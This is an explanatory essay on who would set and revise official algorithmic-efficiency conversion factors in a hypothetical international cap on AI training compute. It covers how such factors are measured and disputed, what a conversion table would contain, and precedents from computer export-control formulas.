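# Who sets and revises official efficiency conversion factors in an international AI compute regime

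## What a conversion factor is and why a compute limit might need one

In a regime that limits the computing power used to train artificial intelligence, a conversion factor is an official number for how efficiently a given training method uses that power. Two developers can run the same number of calculations and produce models of very different ability because one has a better network design or better data. A limit that counts only calculations ignores this difference. To account for it, a regime can multiply the more efficient developer's calculations by a factor above one before comparing the total with the limit. Somebody has to set that factor and revise it when methods change, and those choices determine which models developers may train.

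No international AI compute regime exists, with or without conversion factors. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November their presidents agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included the agreement, and quotes President Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". As reported, neither agreement covers the training of models. There are a few draft treaties, and the main ones count calculations without adjusting for efficiency.

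### From FLOP to effective compute

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the very large set of numbers that determine its behaviour, by repeatedly running data through it. This work is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each is one elementary calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in a standard computer format. One Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres, performs about 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). A run of 10^25 FLOP would therefore occupy some 53,000 of these chips for a week, or about a thousand for a year, if they never stood idle.

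*Raw compute* is the number of operations a training run uses, whatever the developer's methods. A *cap* is the most compute a single training run may use. The definition of a run affects how much compute counts towards the cap, and sources differ on it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, include any process that optimises a model's parameters, from the first long pass over a large dataset (pre-training) to later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because in 2024 fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute.

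Even a raw count of operations needs a convention about number formats, because chips can use longer, more precise numbers or shorter ones that take less work to process. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, which leaves open how to count a run in a shorter format. Scher and colleagues use either the 16-bit equivalent or the total in the format used, whichever is higher. That is already a small conversion rule, but it adjusts only for the type of arithmetic, not for how well the developer uses it.

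*Algorithmic efficiency* describes how much compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. Better architectures (the way a network is laid out), data and training techniques all reduce that amount. *Effective compute* combines this saving with the raw count in a single figure, which is the raw compute the developer would have needed to get the same result with a fixed older method. That older method is the *reference recipe*, a dated, fully specified way of training whose conversion factor is 1 by definition.

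*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the gain from switching algorithms precisely. If training with a new algorithm A′ on C/f(C) operations matches the performance of training with an old algorithm A on C operations, the gain is f(C). A method that gets the reference recipe's result with half the compute has a gain of 2. The gain depends on C, so the same method can have a gain of 1.3 in a small run and 2 in a large one. An official factor given as a single number therefore has to come with the amount of compute at which it applies.

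A regime with conversion factors would then calculate:

effective compute = raw compute × the product of the factors for the methods used

Suppose the cap is 10^25 effective FLOP. A developer plans a run of 3×10^24 raw FLOP with a new architecture, whose factor is 1.5, and a new way of preparing data, whose factor is 2. The run counts as 3×10^24 × 1.5 × 2 = 9×10^24 effective FLOP, which is under the cap, so it may go ahead. The two factors multiply to 3, and a product above 3.33 would block the run, so an error of about 11% in the official numbers could change whether it is allowed.

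Multiplying the factors assumes that each method saves the same proportion whether or not the other is in use. This is a simplification, but AI companies already make similar calculations. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of the AI developer Anthropic multiplies a threefold increase in compute by a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency to get a ninefold "effective scaleup". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) went further, making a fourfold rise in effective compute one of the triggers for comprehensive safety testing. Under that version, Anthropic inferred effective compute from the model's measured performance rather than from a list of methods. It also called the measurement an open research question and reserved the right to replace the metric. States bound by a cap would find it harder to replace their metric than a company that sets its own.

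### Moving a factor and moving the cap

The drafts closest to an international limit use no conversion factors and make the threshold adjustable. Miotti sets a moratorium at 10^24 FLOP and has the parties review it at least once a year, arguing that dangerous systems will need less compute over time. Scher and colleagues also start at 10^24 FLOP and let a technical body propose changes. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, describes others with limits at 10^23, 10^24 and 2.5×10^25 FLOP, and one that uses qualitative levels of risk.

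It may look as if these drafts have escaped the problem of choosing factors. They have not, and a line of algebra shows why. Write R for a run's raw compute, g for a factor that applies to every run, f for the product of the run's other factors, and L for the cap. The run may go ahead if

R × g × f ≤ L

and dividing both sides by g gives

R × f ≤ L / g.

Doubling the conversion factor g has the same effect as halving the compute limit L. If every developer adopts a data technique worth a factor of 2, the regime can either add that factor to its table or halve the limit, and the same runs will be allowed. A regime that never mentions factors but occasionally lowers its raw compute limit to keep up with better methods is still setting g implicitly, because someone has to estimate how much methods have improved and someone has to decide how much of that estimate to act on.

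Heim and Koessler observe that lowering a threshold at the pace of efficiency gains would keep it tied to the same level of capability. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) suggests adjusting the limit when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. Comparing those two amounts of compute is how one would measure a conversion factor.

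The equivalence holds only for a factor that all runs share. When developers use different methods, the two instruments have different effects. The run from the example and two larger ones illustrate this, assuming the alternative to factors is dividing the raw cap by 3.

| Run | Raw compute | Product of factors | Effective compute | Raw cap of 10^25 | Effective cap of 10^25 | Raw cap cut to 3.3×10^24 |
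|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example run | 3×10^24 | 3 | 9×10^24 | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Larger run, reference recipe | 6×10^24 | 1 | 6×10^24 | allowed | allowed | prohibited |
| Larger run, both new methods | 6×10^24 | 3 | 1.8×10^25 | allowed | prohibited | prohibited |

The unchanged raw cap allows every run. The lowered raw cap blocks the strongest run, but it also blocks a developer using old methods whose model would be weaker than the one in the first row. Only the effective cap sorts the runs by how capable their models would be, and only if the conversion factors are right.

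Conversion factors can also help separate changes in efficiency from changes in risk tolerance. Heim and Koessler list several reasons for changing a threshold that have nothing to do with efficiency: researchers may learn that models of a certain size pose limited risk, society may get better at managing the risks, or the number of malicious actors may rise or fall. Some of these could justify raising the threshold, while holding capability steady as methods improve would mean lowering it. With a single adjustable threshold, an observer cannot easily tell a correction for better algorithms from a political decision to accept more risk. A regime with factors could adjust its table of factors when methods change and its cap when risk tolerance changes. States would no doubt still fight over the table for political reasons, but this would be easier to see.

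### Whether to use factors at all

A compute limit might need conversion factors because a fixed raw cap permits increasingly capable models. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, reports estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. After one year, a raw cap of 10^25 FLOP would therefore admit a model that used to require between 3×10^25 and 6×10^26 FLOP. The width of that range suggests that factors would be hard to set accurately, but even at the low end, a cap that nobody revises would fail to limit capability. Heim and Koessler also cite techniques applied after pre-training that produce gains equivalent to a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute while adding very little to the raw count.

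The past contributions of compute and algorithms to AI progress are a poor guide to their contributions under a compute cap. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found weak support for the view that growth in compute explains more of the improvement since 2014 than better algorithms do. But during that period, developers could buy as much hardware as they could afford. A cap stops compute from growing for the largest runs, so any further progress in those runs has to come from better methods.

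The case against factors is that they require judgement, whereas raw FLOP can be counted and checked. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a companion to the draft by Scher and colleagues, points out that developers can estimate total FLOP accurately before training begins and that outsiders can verify it by monitoring the chips. A factor is harder to estimate and verify. Someone must first choose a test for deciding when two methods perform equally well, and Heim and Koessler report no agreement on which test to use. An inspector must also know which methods the developer used, and these are often among its most valuable secrets. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended against using effective compute in regulation, although they judged it more closely related to risk than raw compute and called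 it a highly promising metric.

A single conversion factor may also be inadequate. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation that relies on effective compute, lists what the concept leaves out. Progress may differ between small and large scales. It may also reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities faster than it extends the frontier, as when developers train a small model to imitate a large one. A factor derived from such imitation would overstate what the method adds to a run at the frontier. GATE still uses the concept as a useful abstraction for economic forecasting, but it may not be good enough to justify prohibiting a training run.

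These objections are serious, but some are weaker than they first appear. Heim and Koessler object that effective compute is unknown until after training. This is true if it is measured from the finished model. If a table of conversion factors is fixed in advance, a developer can calculate effective compute before training by multiplying planned operations by the published factors. The result is still uncertain because the factors are forecasts from earlier runs. Raw FLOP also has less of an advantage in practice than in theory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing compute rules have no independent technical mechanism for verifying the training compute that developers report.

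The comparison seems to depend on how much methods will improve once a cap is in force. Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better algorithms and allow only listed techniques in larger runs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute accordingly argues that raw compute tracks capability reasonably well "especially when algorithmic progress is restricted". If such restrictions worked, the factors would hardly change and a table of them would add little. If the restrictions partly failed, or if states refused to restrict research in the first place, the regime would have to correct for better methods through either the factors or the cap. Neither would help if methods improved so much that dangerous models could be trained on hardware nobody monitors. Barnett notes that limits on compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically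 dangerous model.

### Measuring, choosing, binding

"Setting the factor" covers three tasks, and it is worth keeping them apart because different people might do them.

The scientific part is measurement, which means estimating how much compute a method saves on a stated test and at a stated scale. The result is usually a range. Suppose studies of the data technique in the example put its factor between 1.6 and 2.6. The run would then count as 7.2×10^24 effective FLOP at the low end, which is well within the cap, and 1.17×10^25 at the high end, which is over it.

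The official value has to be a single number in that range. More experiments may narrow the range, but they will not determine whether it is worse to stop a harmless run or to let a dangerous one through. A cautious regime would pick something near 2.6, while one worried about lost benefits would pick something lower.

Making the value binding is a legal act. States have no obligation to block a run because of a number in a technical report until the treaty's procedure gives that number legal force. That procedure could require a vote of the *governing council*, the body of member states that approves, amends or vetoes technical proposals.

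Three groups could carry out these tasks. A *secretariat*, the treaty organisation's permanent technical staff under a director-general, could measure methods continuously and propose values to the council. An *expert panel* of scientists who are not permanent staff could meet periodically, assess the evidence and recommend factors. Developers could also calculate the factors for their own methods and submit them to auditors. They know the most about those methods, but they would also gain from a low factor.

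## How a factor is measured and why experts disagree

A laboratory measures a training method's factor by training models with and without the method and comparing how much compute each needs to reach the same result. In the running example, a new data technique has a factor of 2. If the laboratory had measured 3, the run would count as 3×10^24 × 1.5 × 3 = 1.35×10^25 effective FLOP instead of 9×10^24, and the cap of 10^25 would prohibit it. Experts disagree about efficiency gains by much more than the difference between 2 and 3. More experiments would settle some but not all of this disagreement, because a method's factor depends on where and how one measures it.

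### The measurement step by step

A controlled measurement has five steps:

1. Write down the reference recipe in full, including the architecture, the data, the settings and the rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more data.
2. Choose a performance target. For changes to the network this is usually a value of the *loss*, a number for how badly a model predicts text it has not seen.
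3. Train models of several sizes with the reference recipe, then train another set that differs only in the new technique.
4. Fit a curve of performance against compute to each set.
5. Find how much compute each curve needs to reach the target, and divide the reference recipe's amount by the new technique's amount.

Loss tends to fall with compute along a curve of the form

loss = E + A × C^(−α)

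where C is the training compute, E is the loss that would remain however much compute one used, and A and α are constants that the laboratory fits to its runs. Write A₀ for the reference recipe's constant and A₁ for the new technique's. If both curves have the same α, setting the two losses equal gives

factor = (A₀ / A₁)^(1/α)

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports an α of 0.093 for a modern Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. The formula raises the measured ratio to the power 1/α, or about 11, so a 1% error in the ratio becomes an 11% error in the factor. That error is as large as the margin by which the example run stays under the cap.

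To measure the effect of a change in training data, a laboratory usually compares models on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) instead of loss, because loss depends on the text used to measure it. Benchmark results are noisier. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose public model recipes and text collections to represent each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained combinations of them at five compute budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP, repeating the runs behind their scaling curves at least three times, and compared average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, the 2025 data had a factor of 12.0 relative to the 2019 data, and the 2025 model recipe had a factor of 3.7 relative to the 2019 recipe.

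Experiments of this size take little compute. A single A100 chip at its rated speed can perform 10^19 FLOP in about nine hours, but the run in the example is 300,000 times larger.

### Experiments, regressions and benchmark comparisons

An *ablation* is an experiment that changes or removes one component of a recipe. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports ablations on a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. Most single changes had a factor below 2. A newer way of encoding word order had a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function, which lets a network represent more than straight-line relationships, had a factor of 1.17. The AdamW optimiser, a procedure for adjusting the parameters, had a factor of 1.67 over an older one.

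Of the three methods, only ablations can attribute a gain to a particular technique, but laboratories still get different results. For the same word-order encoding, the paper cites earlier estimates of a 70% gain and a 10% to 30% gain. It also cites work in which the older optimiser performs nearly as well as the newer one once researchers find better settings for it. A poorly tuned reference recipe makes every new technique look better than it is, and nobody can prove that a recipe is perfectly tuned.

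In a regression, researchers collect the training compute, performance and release date of models that developers have already released, then fit an equation that splits the improvement between compute and a remainder, which they credit to better methods. *Algorithmic progress in language models* used models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that efficiency doubled every eight months, or rose about 3× a year, for a total gain of 22,000×. A regression can include the largest models, as well as methods that developers never published. It could help a regime set a factor shared by all runs, or lower the cap. But it cannot show which method produced the gain, so it could not supply the factor for the data technique in the example.

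The estimated split between compute and methods is unreliable because the developers with the most compute may also have the best methods. The 2024 regression assumed that all developers were equally efficient at any given date. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), which shares an author with that regression, acknowledges that this assumption is clearly false. It cites researcher Parker Whitfill's argument that the resulting bias could run in either direction and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than estimated.

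Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate compute from methods by looking at families of models that share a recipe and differ in size. They first combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. Within three families of Meta's Llama models, they estimated how much capability rises with the logarithm of compute, and found an average slope of 0.168. They then calculated how much the best models improved each year beyond what their extra compute explained, which was 0.297 units. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of

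exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The main weakness of the estimate is the slope, which comes from only twelve models. Using the slope from Llama 3.1 alone gives about 20× a year, while using the slope from Llama 2 gives 4×. The full range is 1× to 50×. When Ho and colleagues instead estimated the slope from every model with known compute, they got 2.7×, although this version probably counts some gains from better methods as gains from compute.

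Researchers can also skip the equation and compare benchmark scores directly. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), does this for models released between 2023 and 2025. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, it draws a line through the models that set successive records for reaching that score with the least training compute. The compute needed fell by 16× a year on the median line and by 57× a year on a weighted average of the lines. Individual lines ranged from 2× to 30,000× a year.

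In the comments on the post, Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that results this scattered could not be reliable and that later models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks. He also suspected at first that two inefficient models caused the high figure, but withdrew that point after the post's author removed both and the median stayed at 16×. He agreed that 3× a year is too low for this kind of progress.

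Ho and colleagues had tried the same approach as a check on their main result, and they give an example of how it can go wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million.

| Estimate | Basis | Efficiency gain per year |
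|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data trained at up to 10^19 FLOP, 2019–2025 | 1.57× |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Small experiments and published estimates, extrapolated to the scale of 2023 | 2.1× |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Regression on released models, 2012–2023 | about 3× |
| Ho and colleagues | Best models each year, adjusted for compute | 6× (1× to 50×) |
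| Epoch AI | Personal best guess, including post-training | 10× (2× to 50×) |
| MIRI | Least compute needed for a given benchmark score, 2023–2025 | 16× to 57× |

These figures do not all measure the same thing. MIRI's estimate is for *catch-up* progress, meaning how fast the compute needed for a capability falls after someone first reaches it. Later developers know that the goal is attainable and can train on the earlier model's output, so catch-up should be faster than progress at the frontier. Even estimates that agree may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. One is the 2024 regression, another is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third comes from the falling price of using models.

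States would have to decide which kind of progress a treaty should track. They need an estimate for the frontier if they mainly want to delay the first dangerous model, and the catch-up rate if they want to stop others from reproducing it. If a council lowered a raw cap of 10^25 FLOP to keep pace with progress, next year's limit would be 3.3×10^24 FLOP using the 2024 regression and about 6×10^23 using MIRI's median.

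### A factor changes with scale

The simple formula for the factor assumed that both curves have the same α. If the reference recipe has α₀ and the new technique has α₁, the factor becomes

factor = (A₀ / A₁)^(1/α₁) × C^(1 − α₀/α₁)

where C is the compute used with the reference recipe. When α₁ is larger, the exponent on C is positive and the factor keeps growing with the size of the run.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports such a difference between the Transformer and an older architecture, the LSTM, whose α was only 0.067. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the curves to the largest compute budgets common in 2017 gives a ratio of about 77. By the same reasoning, most of the efficiency gained between 2012 and 2023 came from two changes that became more valuable as developers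 bought more compute: the switch to Transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data.

The evidence for this comes from models with at most 29 million parameters. Epoch AI finds the scale argument plausible but objects to extrapolating across five orders of magnitude, because the effect of scale might be different for larger models. The paper's sensitivity analysis supports the objection. Its curves fit the measured points very closely, but changing the gap between the two values of α by 25% moves the total gain from 3,360× to between 485× and 35,860×, even if both curves still match the measurements at 10^16 FLOP.

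For some other techniques, small experiments may be a fair guide to the factor. When the researchers reverted four newer components of the Transformer, α changed only from 0.093 to 0.089, and the choice of optimiser also made little difference to it. The factor for a data technique may instead shrink as models grow. Patel and Han suggest that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well as good text. A factor of 3 measured for the example's data technique at 10^19 FLOP could therefore be too high for the run the regime needs to judge.

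The choice of reference recipe matters for the same reason. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a series of ever larger Transformers with one added improvement appears to gain 63% in efficiency each year when compared with an LSTM, but has a constant efficiency factor of 2 when compared with an ordinary Transformer. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) explains that one can mistake the growing advantage of a single old invention for a stream of new ones. A regime that kept an old reference recipe would therefore record steady progress even if nobody had discovered anything new.

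Measuring at full scale would avoid extrapolation, but it takes a lot of compute and a cap may forbid it. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that all the experiments in the original Transformer paper used 4×10^19 FLOP, and notes that confirming a technique at scale often takes much more compute than inventing it. Suppose the example's factors really multiply to 4.5. A laboratory using the reference recipe would then need 1.35×10^25 raw FLOP to match the developer's model, which is above the cap. It could stop at 10^25 and check whether its model was still worse than the developer's, but only if someone had already carried out the disputed run.

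### A factor depends on the test

The 2019 text collection in the Patel and Han experiment was web pages that Reddit users had linked to. A later collection, the Pile, added research papers, computer code, legal opinions and patents, and did much worse. The ten benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, so there was little reason for patents or code to help. Patel and Han expect that a test of coding or problem-solving would give very different numbers. They also found that one newer model recipe did worse than GPT-2 on the benchmarks at 10^19 FLOP but better on loss. Part of that difference may be noise, but a regulator using the benchmarks would have given the newer recipe a factor below 1, while one using loss would have given it a factor above 1.

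Averaging many benchmarks reduces this problem but does not remove it. Ho and colleagues found that their single scale predicted most scores well, but Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that tests whether a model can identify where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern. A method that mainly improves coding would get a large factor from one test and a small one from another, and both measurements could be correct. If the treaty exists to prevent automated cyberattacks, for example, the coding result is arguably the relevant one, but states would have to agree on that before anyone could measure the factor.

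### Factors do not simply multiply

Experiments suggest that multiplying the factors of separate methods overstates their combined gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested four Transformer components whose separate factors multiply to 3.55, but changing all four at once gave a gain of only 1.33. For the full step from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, the product was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9. Patel and Han found that better data and better models together gave a gain of 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years, while the separate factors of 12.0 and 3.7 multiply to about 44. In all three cases, the product is about 2.7 to 3 times the combined gain.

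One likely reason is that developers design the parts of a recipe to work together. Removing one part from a modern recipe can hurt performance more than its absence did in an older recipe built without it, so the ablation overstates that part's contribution. Two techniques may also correct the same weakness.

When Patel and Han measured the compute savings from data and models together, the result was well below the product of the two separate savings factors. They describe the gains as mostly independent because adding a data effect and a model effect accounts for 88% of the variation in their benchmark scores. But that figure refers to benchmark points at a single compute budget, so it does not justify multiplying the factors.

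The interaction between the two techniques could again change whether the example run is allowed. With a data factor of 3, the product of the two factors is 4.5, which puts the run over the cap. If the techniques together were worth only 3.3, about 27% less, the run would count as 9.9×10^24 effective FLOP and could go ahead. The shortfalls in the experiments were above 60%, although those cases combined larger bundles of changes.

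Testing the whole recipe at once avoids the multiplication, but the measured gain still depends on how it is calculated. For the same pair of recipes, the gain is 1.33 when calculated from the fitted curves and 2.7 when calculated from individual training runs.

### When there is no ratio to measure

A factor exists only if the reference recipe can reach the target with some amount of compute. If its performance levels off below the target, the ratio is undefined. Ho and colleagues point out that the early language models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is clearly the better model. A laboratory whose reference recipe scores zero at every size it tests learns only that the factor is larger than the largest ratio it tested. It could switch to an easier benchmark, but that would not measure the ability that made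 the new method important.

This is most likely to happen with *post-training*, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pre-training and can give a model new abilities. Epoch AI says that no published estimate fully captures these gains, because developers release too little data on how much compute they use for post-training. One estimate cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* is that moving from conventional models to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, is equivalent to using 10 times more pre-training compute.

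Part of that gain comes from compute spent after training. Commenters on the MIRI post observed that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores about 50 on the benchmark index when it reasons at length and 41 when it does not. Both scores come from the same training run, so the run's factor depends on how long the tester lets the model work. MIRI's estimate uses each model's highest reasoning setting but leaves out the compute needed to run the model that way, which makes recent training methods look more efficient.

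*Distillation*, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, raises a similar question about which compute to count. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model BERT while using 3% of its training compute. If only DistilBERT's own training is counted, the factor is more than 30. But DistilBERT could not exist without BERT, and training both took 103% of BERT's compute, so there is no saving if both are counted. The treaty would have to say whether the larger model's compute belongs to the smaller model's total, because more experiments would not resolve this.

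### What can be measured well enough for a rule

A regime needs more precise factors for runs closer to the cap. A run of 10^23 raw FLOP would need a combined factor above 100 to exceed a cap of 10^25, so it hardly matters whether the factor for a data technique is 2 or 3. A run of 10^24 would need a combined factor above only 10. The regime could clear many smaller runs with rough measurements if it used a recent reference recipe and dealt with post-training and distillation separately.

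Some factors need almost no measurement. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations used in two leading open models and found that nine required negligible compute to develop. Many of these do mathematically equivalent work more efficiently, for example by moving data around a chip less often. If such a method changes neither the trained model nor the number of operations, its factor is exactly 1.

For changes that do affect the result, the most defensible method is to compare complete recipes at several sizes, on a test that states have agreed on in advance, and report a range. This works best for components like the newer parts of the Transformer, whose advantage stays roughly constant across the sizes tested. It is much less reliable for new architectures, where the factor can grow with every increase in compute, and for data techniques whose effect on large models is unknown.

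Even a careful comparison leaves a wide range. Patel and Han's one-standard-deviation error bars for their joint annual gain put the six-year total between about 11 and 20, and they expect the real uncertainty to be larger because they could not tune every setting. Even if the relative uncertainty for a single technique were half as large, it could still exceed 11%. A regulator using existing methods could not reliably determine whether a run as close to the cap as the one in the example was over or under it.

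## What an official conversion table would contain

Measured factors are ranges that hold only at certain scales and on certain tests. A conversion table has to turn them into entries that a developer can apply before training and an inspector can check. The table below shows what such entries might look like, with invented values that extend the running example.

| Part of the table | Illustrative entry |
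|---|---|
| Reference recipe | A complete published recipe with a fixed date: 1 |
| Number format | Each 16-bit or shorter operation counts once, each 32-bit operation twice |
| Architecture | The new architecture: 1.5, for runs of 10^24 to 10^25 raw FLOP |
| Data | The new way of preparing data: 2, over the same range |
| Post-training | Each operation counts ten times |
| Distillation | Add half of the larger model's effective compute |
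| Combinations | Multiply the factors, unless the table lists a tested value for the combination |
| Unlisted techniques | 3, until someone measures the technique |

### Choices behind the entries

Any competent laboratory should be able to rerun the reference recipe, so the regime has to preserve its training text as well as its architecture and settings. An old recipe makes the factors for modern methods large and often dependent on scale. A newer recipe avoids this, but adopting it changes the cap's unit. Suppose the regime adopts the example developer's recipe, with its combined factor of 3, as the new reference. The run's factor falls from 3 to 1, so the cap must fall from 10^25 to 3.3×10^24 effective FLOP to allow the same runs. If officials forget to lower the cap, they triple the limit without a vote.

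If the table sets a different factor for each range of compute, such as 2 below 10^24 FLOP and 2.5 above, developers have a reason to keep runs just below the threshold. A formula that varies smoothly with compute removes the jump, but someone still has to decide whether to apply it to runs larger than any tested.

The draft by Scher and colleagues sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, a tenth of the general limit for training runs. For a run that consists only of post-training, this has the same effect as a conversion factor of 10. Scher and colleagues chose the low limit to prevent large modifications to models trained before the agreement, and did not base it on a measurement of efficiency.

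Distillation fits badly into a list of multipliers because its benefit depends on the larger model. It works better to add a share of the larger model's compute to the smaller model's total. Suppose a developer uses 10^24 FLOP to train a small model to imitate one that took 8×10^24 effective FLOP. The small model counts as 10^24 if the share is zero, 5×10^24 if it is half and 9×10^24 if it is the whole. A share of zero would leave open a loophole that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists among the ways around existing thresholds. Adding the whole amount closes it, but if a developer distils ten small models from one large model, the large model's compute is counted ten times.

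The default factor for unlisted techniques may matter more than any single row in the table. If the example's data technique were not yet listed, a default of 3 would put the run at 1.35×10^25 effective FLOP and prohibit it, while a default of 1 would put it at 4.5×10^24, well under the cap. A default of 1 would also give developers a reason to keep techniques secret, since a technique never submitted for measurement would add nothing to a run's effective FLOP. A high default would give them a reason to submit evidence for a lower factor.

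The right default is hard to determine. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of average progress in one step. A default of 3 would have missed most of that gain, while a default of 8 would have covered it but would also prohibit the example run for using almost any minor novelty.

### One factor or many

A regime could avoid most of these rows by publishing one factor for the state of the art and applying it to every run. Whoever keeps the table would have wide discretion in choosing that factor, because estimates of annual progress differ so much. After choosing it, they would have almost no discretion and could not favour one developer over another. As with a lowered raw cap, a single factor would put developers that still use old methods at a disadvantage.

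Listing techniques in separate rows makes each factor easier to measure, but it adds decisions about which row a technique belongs in and whether a modified version still counts. If only one developer uses a technique, setting its factor amounts to a ruling on that developer. States could also bargain over factors, accepting a low one for another country's favourite method in return for a low one for their own.

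| Choice | Less discretion | More discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the reference recipe | On fixed dates, with a formula for converting the cap | When the keeper considers it outdated |
| Scale | Published formula, with a rule for untested sizes | Keeper extrapolates case by case |
| Combinations | Always multiply | Keeper chooses which combinations to test |
| Unlisted techniques | One fixed default | Keeper estimates a value for each |
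| Classifying techniques | By measurable features | By resemblance to a listed technique |

The options in the middle column are more predictable but not necessarily more accurate. For instance, always multiplying the individual gains would overstate the combined gain in the experiments that have tested this. A compromise is to list a few complete recipes, each tested as a whole, and use the itemised rows only for changes to those recipes. The keeper would then have fewer combinations to judge, and most developers could probably start from a listed recipe.

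### Export-control formulas for computer performance

The closest working precedent is the series of formulas that governments use to decide which computers and chips need an export licence. These formulas weight hardware but not algorithms, so a chip has the same score whatever program it runs. But writing them required similar choices about number formats, architectures and combinations.

For more than a decade before 2006, the measure was Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), a rule from the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, sets out the calculation. It starts with the effective rate R of each computing element, which is roughly a processor's arithmetic unit, and adjusts it for the word length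 WL, the number of bits in each number:

TP = R × (1/3 + WL/96)

A 64-bit operation therefore has a weight of 1, and a 16-bit operation has a weight of 1/2. The calculation takes the highest TP across the word lengths that the element supports, then adds up the elements from fastest to slowest:

CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

For elements that share memory, each C is normally 0.75, so four elements of 100 MTOPS score 325 instead of 400. Without shared memory, C falls in steps from 0.75 to 0.30 as the number of elements grows, and slow connections reduce it further. An AI table could discount combined techniques similarly, perhaps by counting the largest factor in full and raising the others to the power 0.75. The example's factors of 2 and 1.5 would then combine to 2.7 instead of 3.

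The CTP weights became misleading when cheap processors gained multimedia instructions, which handle many short numbers at once. A chip that does four 16-bit operations, each weighted 1/2, in the time of one 64-bit operation scores 4 × 1/2 = 2 times what its 64-bit arithmetic alone would earn. The Bureau found that counting short operations overstated these systems' scientific capability by up to a factor of two. CTP also did not distinguish between architectures, and arguably underrated vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers.

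In 2004, the US Departments of Defense and Energy assessed the government's needs and benchmark tests. An interagency group that also included the State and Commerce departments concluded that CTP no longer met national security objectives. The Wassenaar Arrangement, then a group of 40 states that coordinated export controls on arms and dual-use technology, agreed to the new formula and limit in December 2005. The US rule took effect on 24 April 2006.

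The replacement was Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), measured in weighted teraflops (WT):

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

Here R is a processor's peak rate of additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits, in trillions per second. The weight W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other kind. A processor that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic scores zero. The new limit of 0.75 WT corresponded to 0.83 trillion operations a second on vector processors and 2.5 trillion on other processors.

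These two weights are the closest the formulas come to a conversion factor for architecture. The Bureau based 0.9 on an analysis of applications and a standard benchmark, and described 0.3 as a rough approximation. Since 1999, people had suggested alternatives ranging from counting processors to including memory and connection speeds, but all of them raised problems of definition or required more proprietary data from manufacturers. Using even two weights required a precise definition of a vector processor, which must have at least two vector units and eight vector registers of at least 64 elements each. A processor with 63-element registers would therefore be weighted at 0.3 instead of 0.9.

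The performance limit reflected both measurement and the fact that Chinese groups had already built fast clusters from ordinary parts, which export controls could not easily stop.

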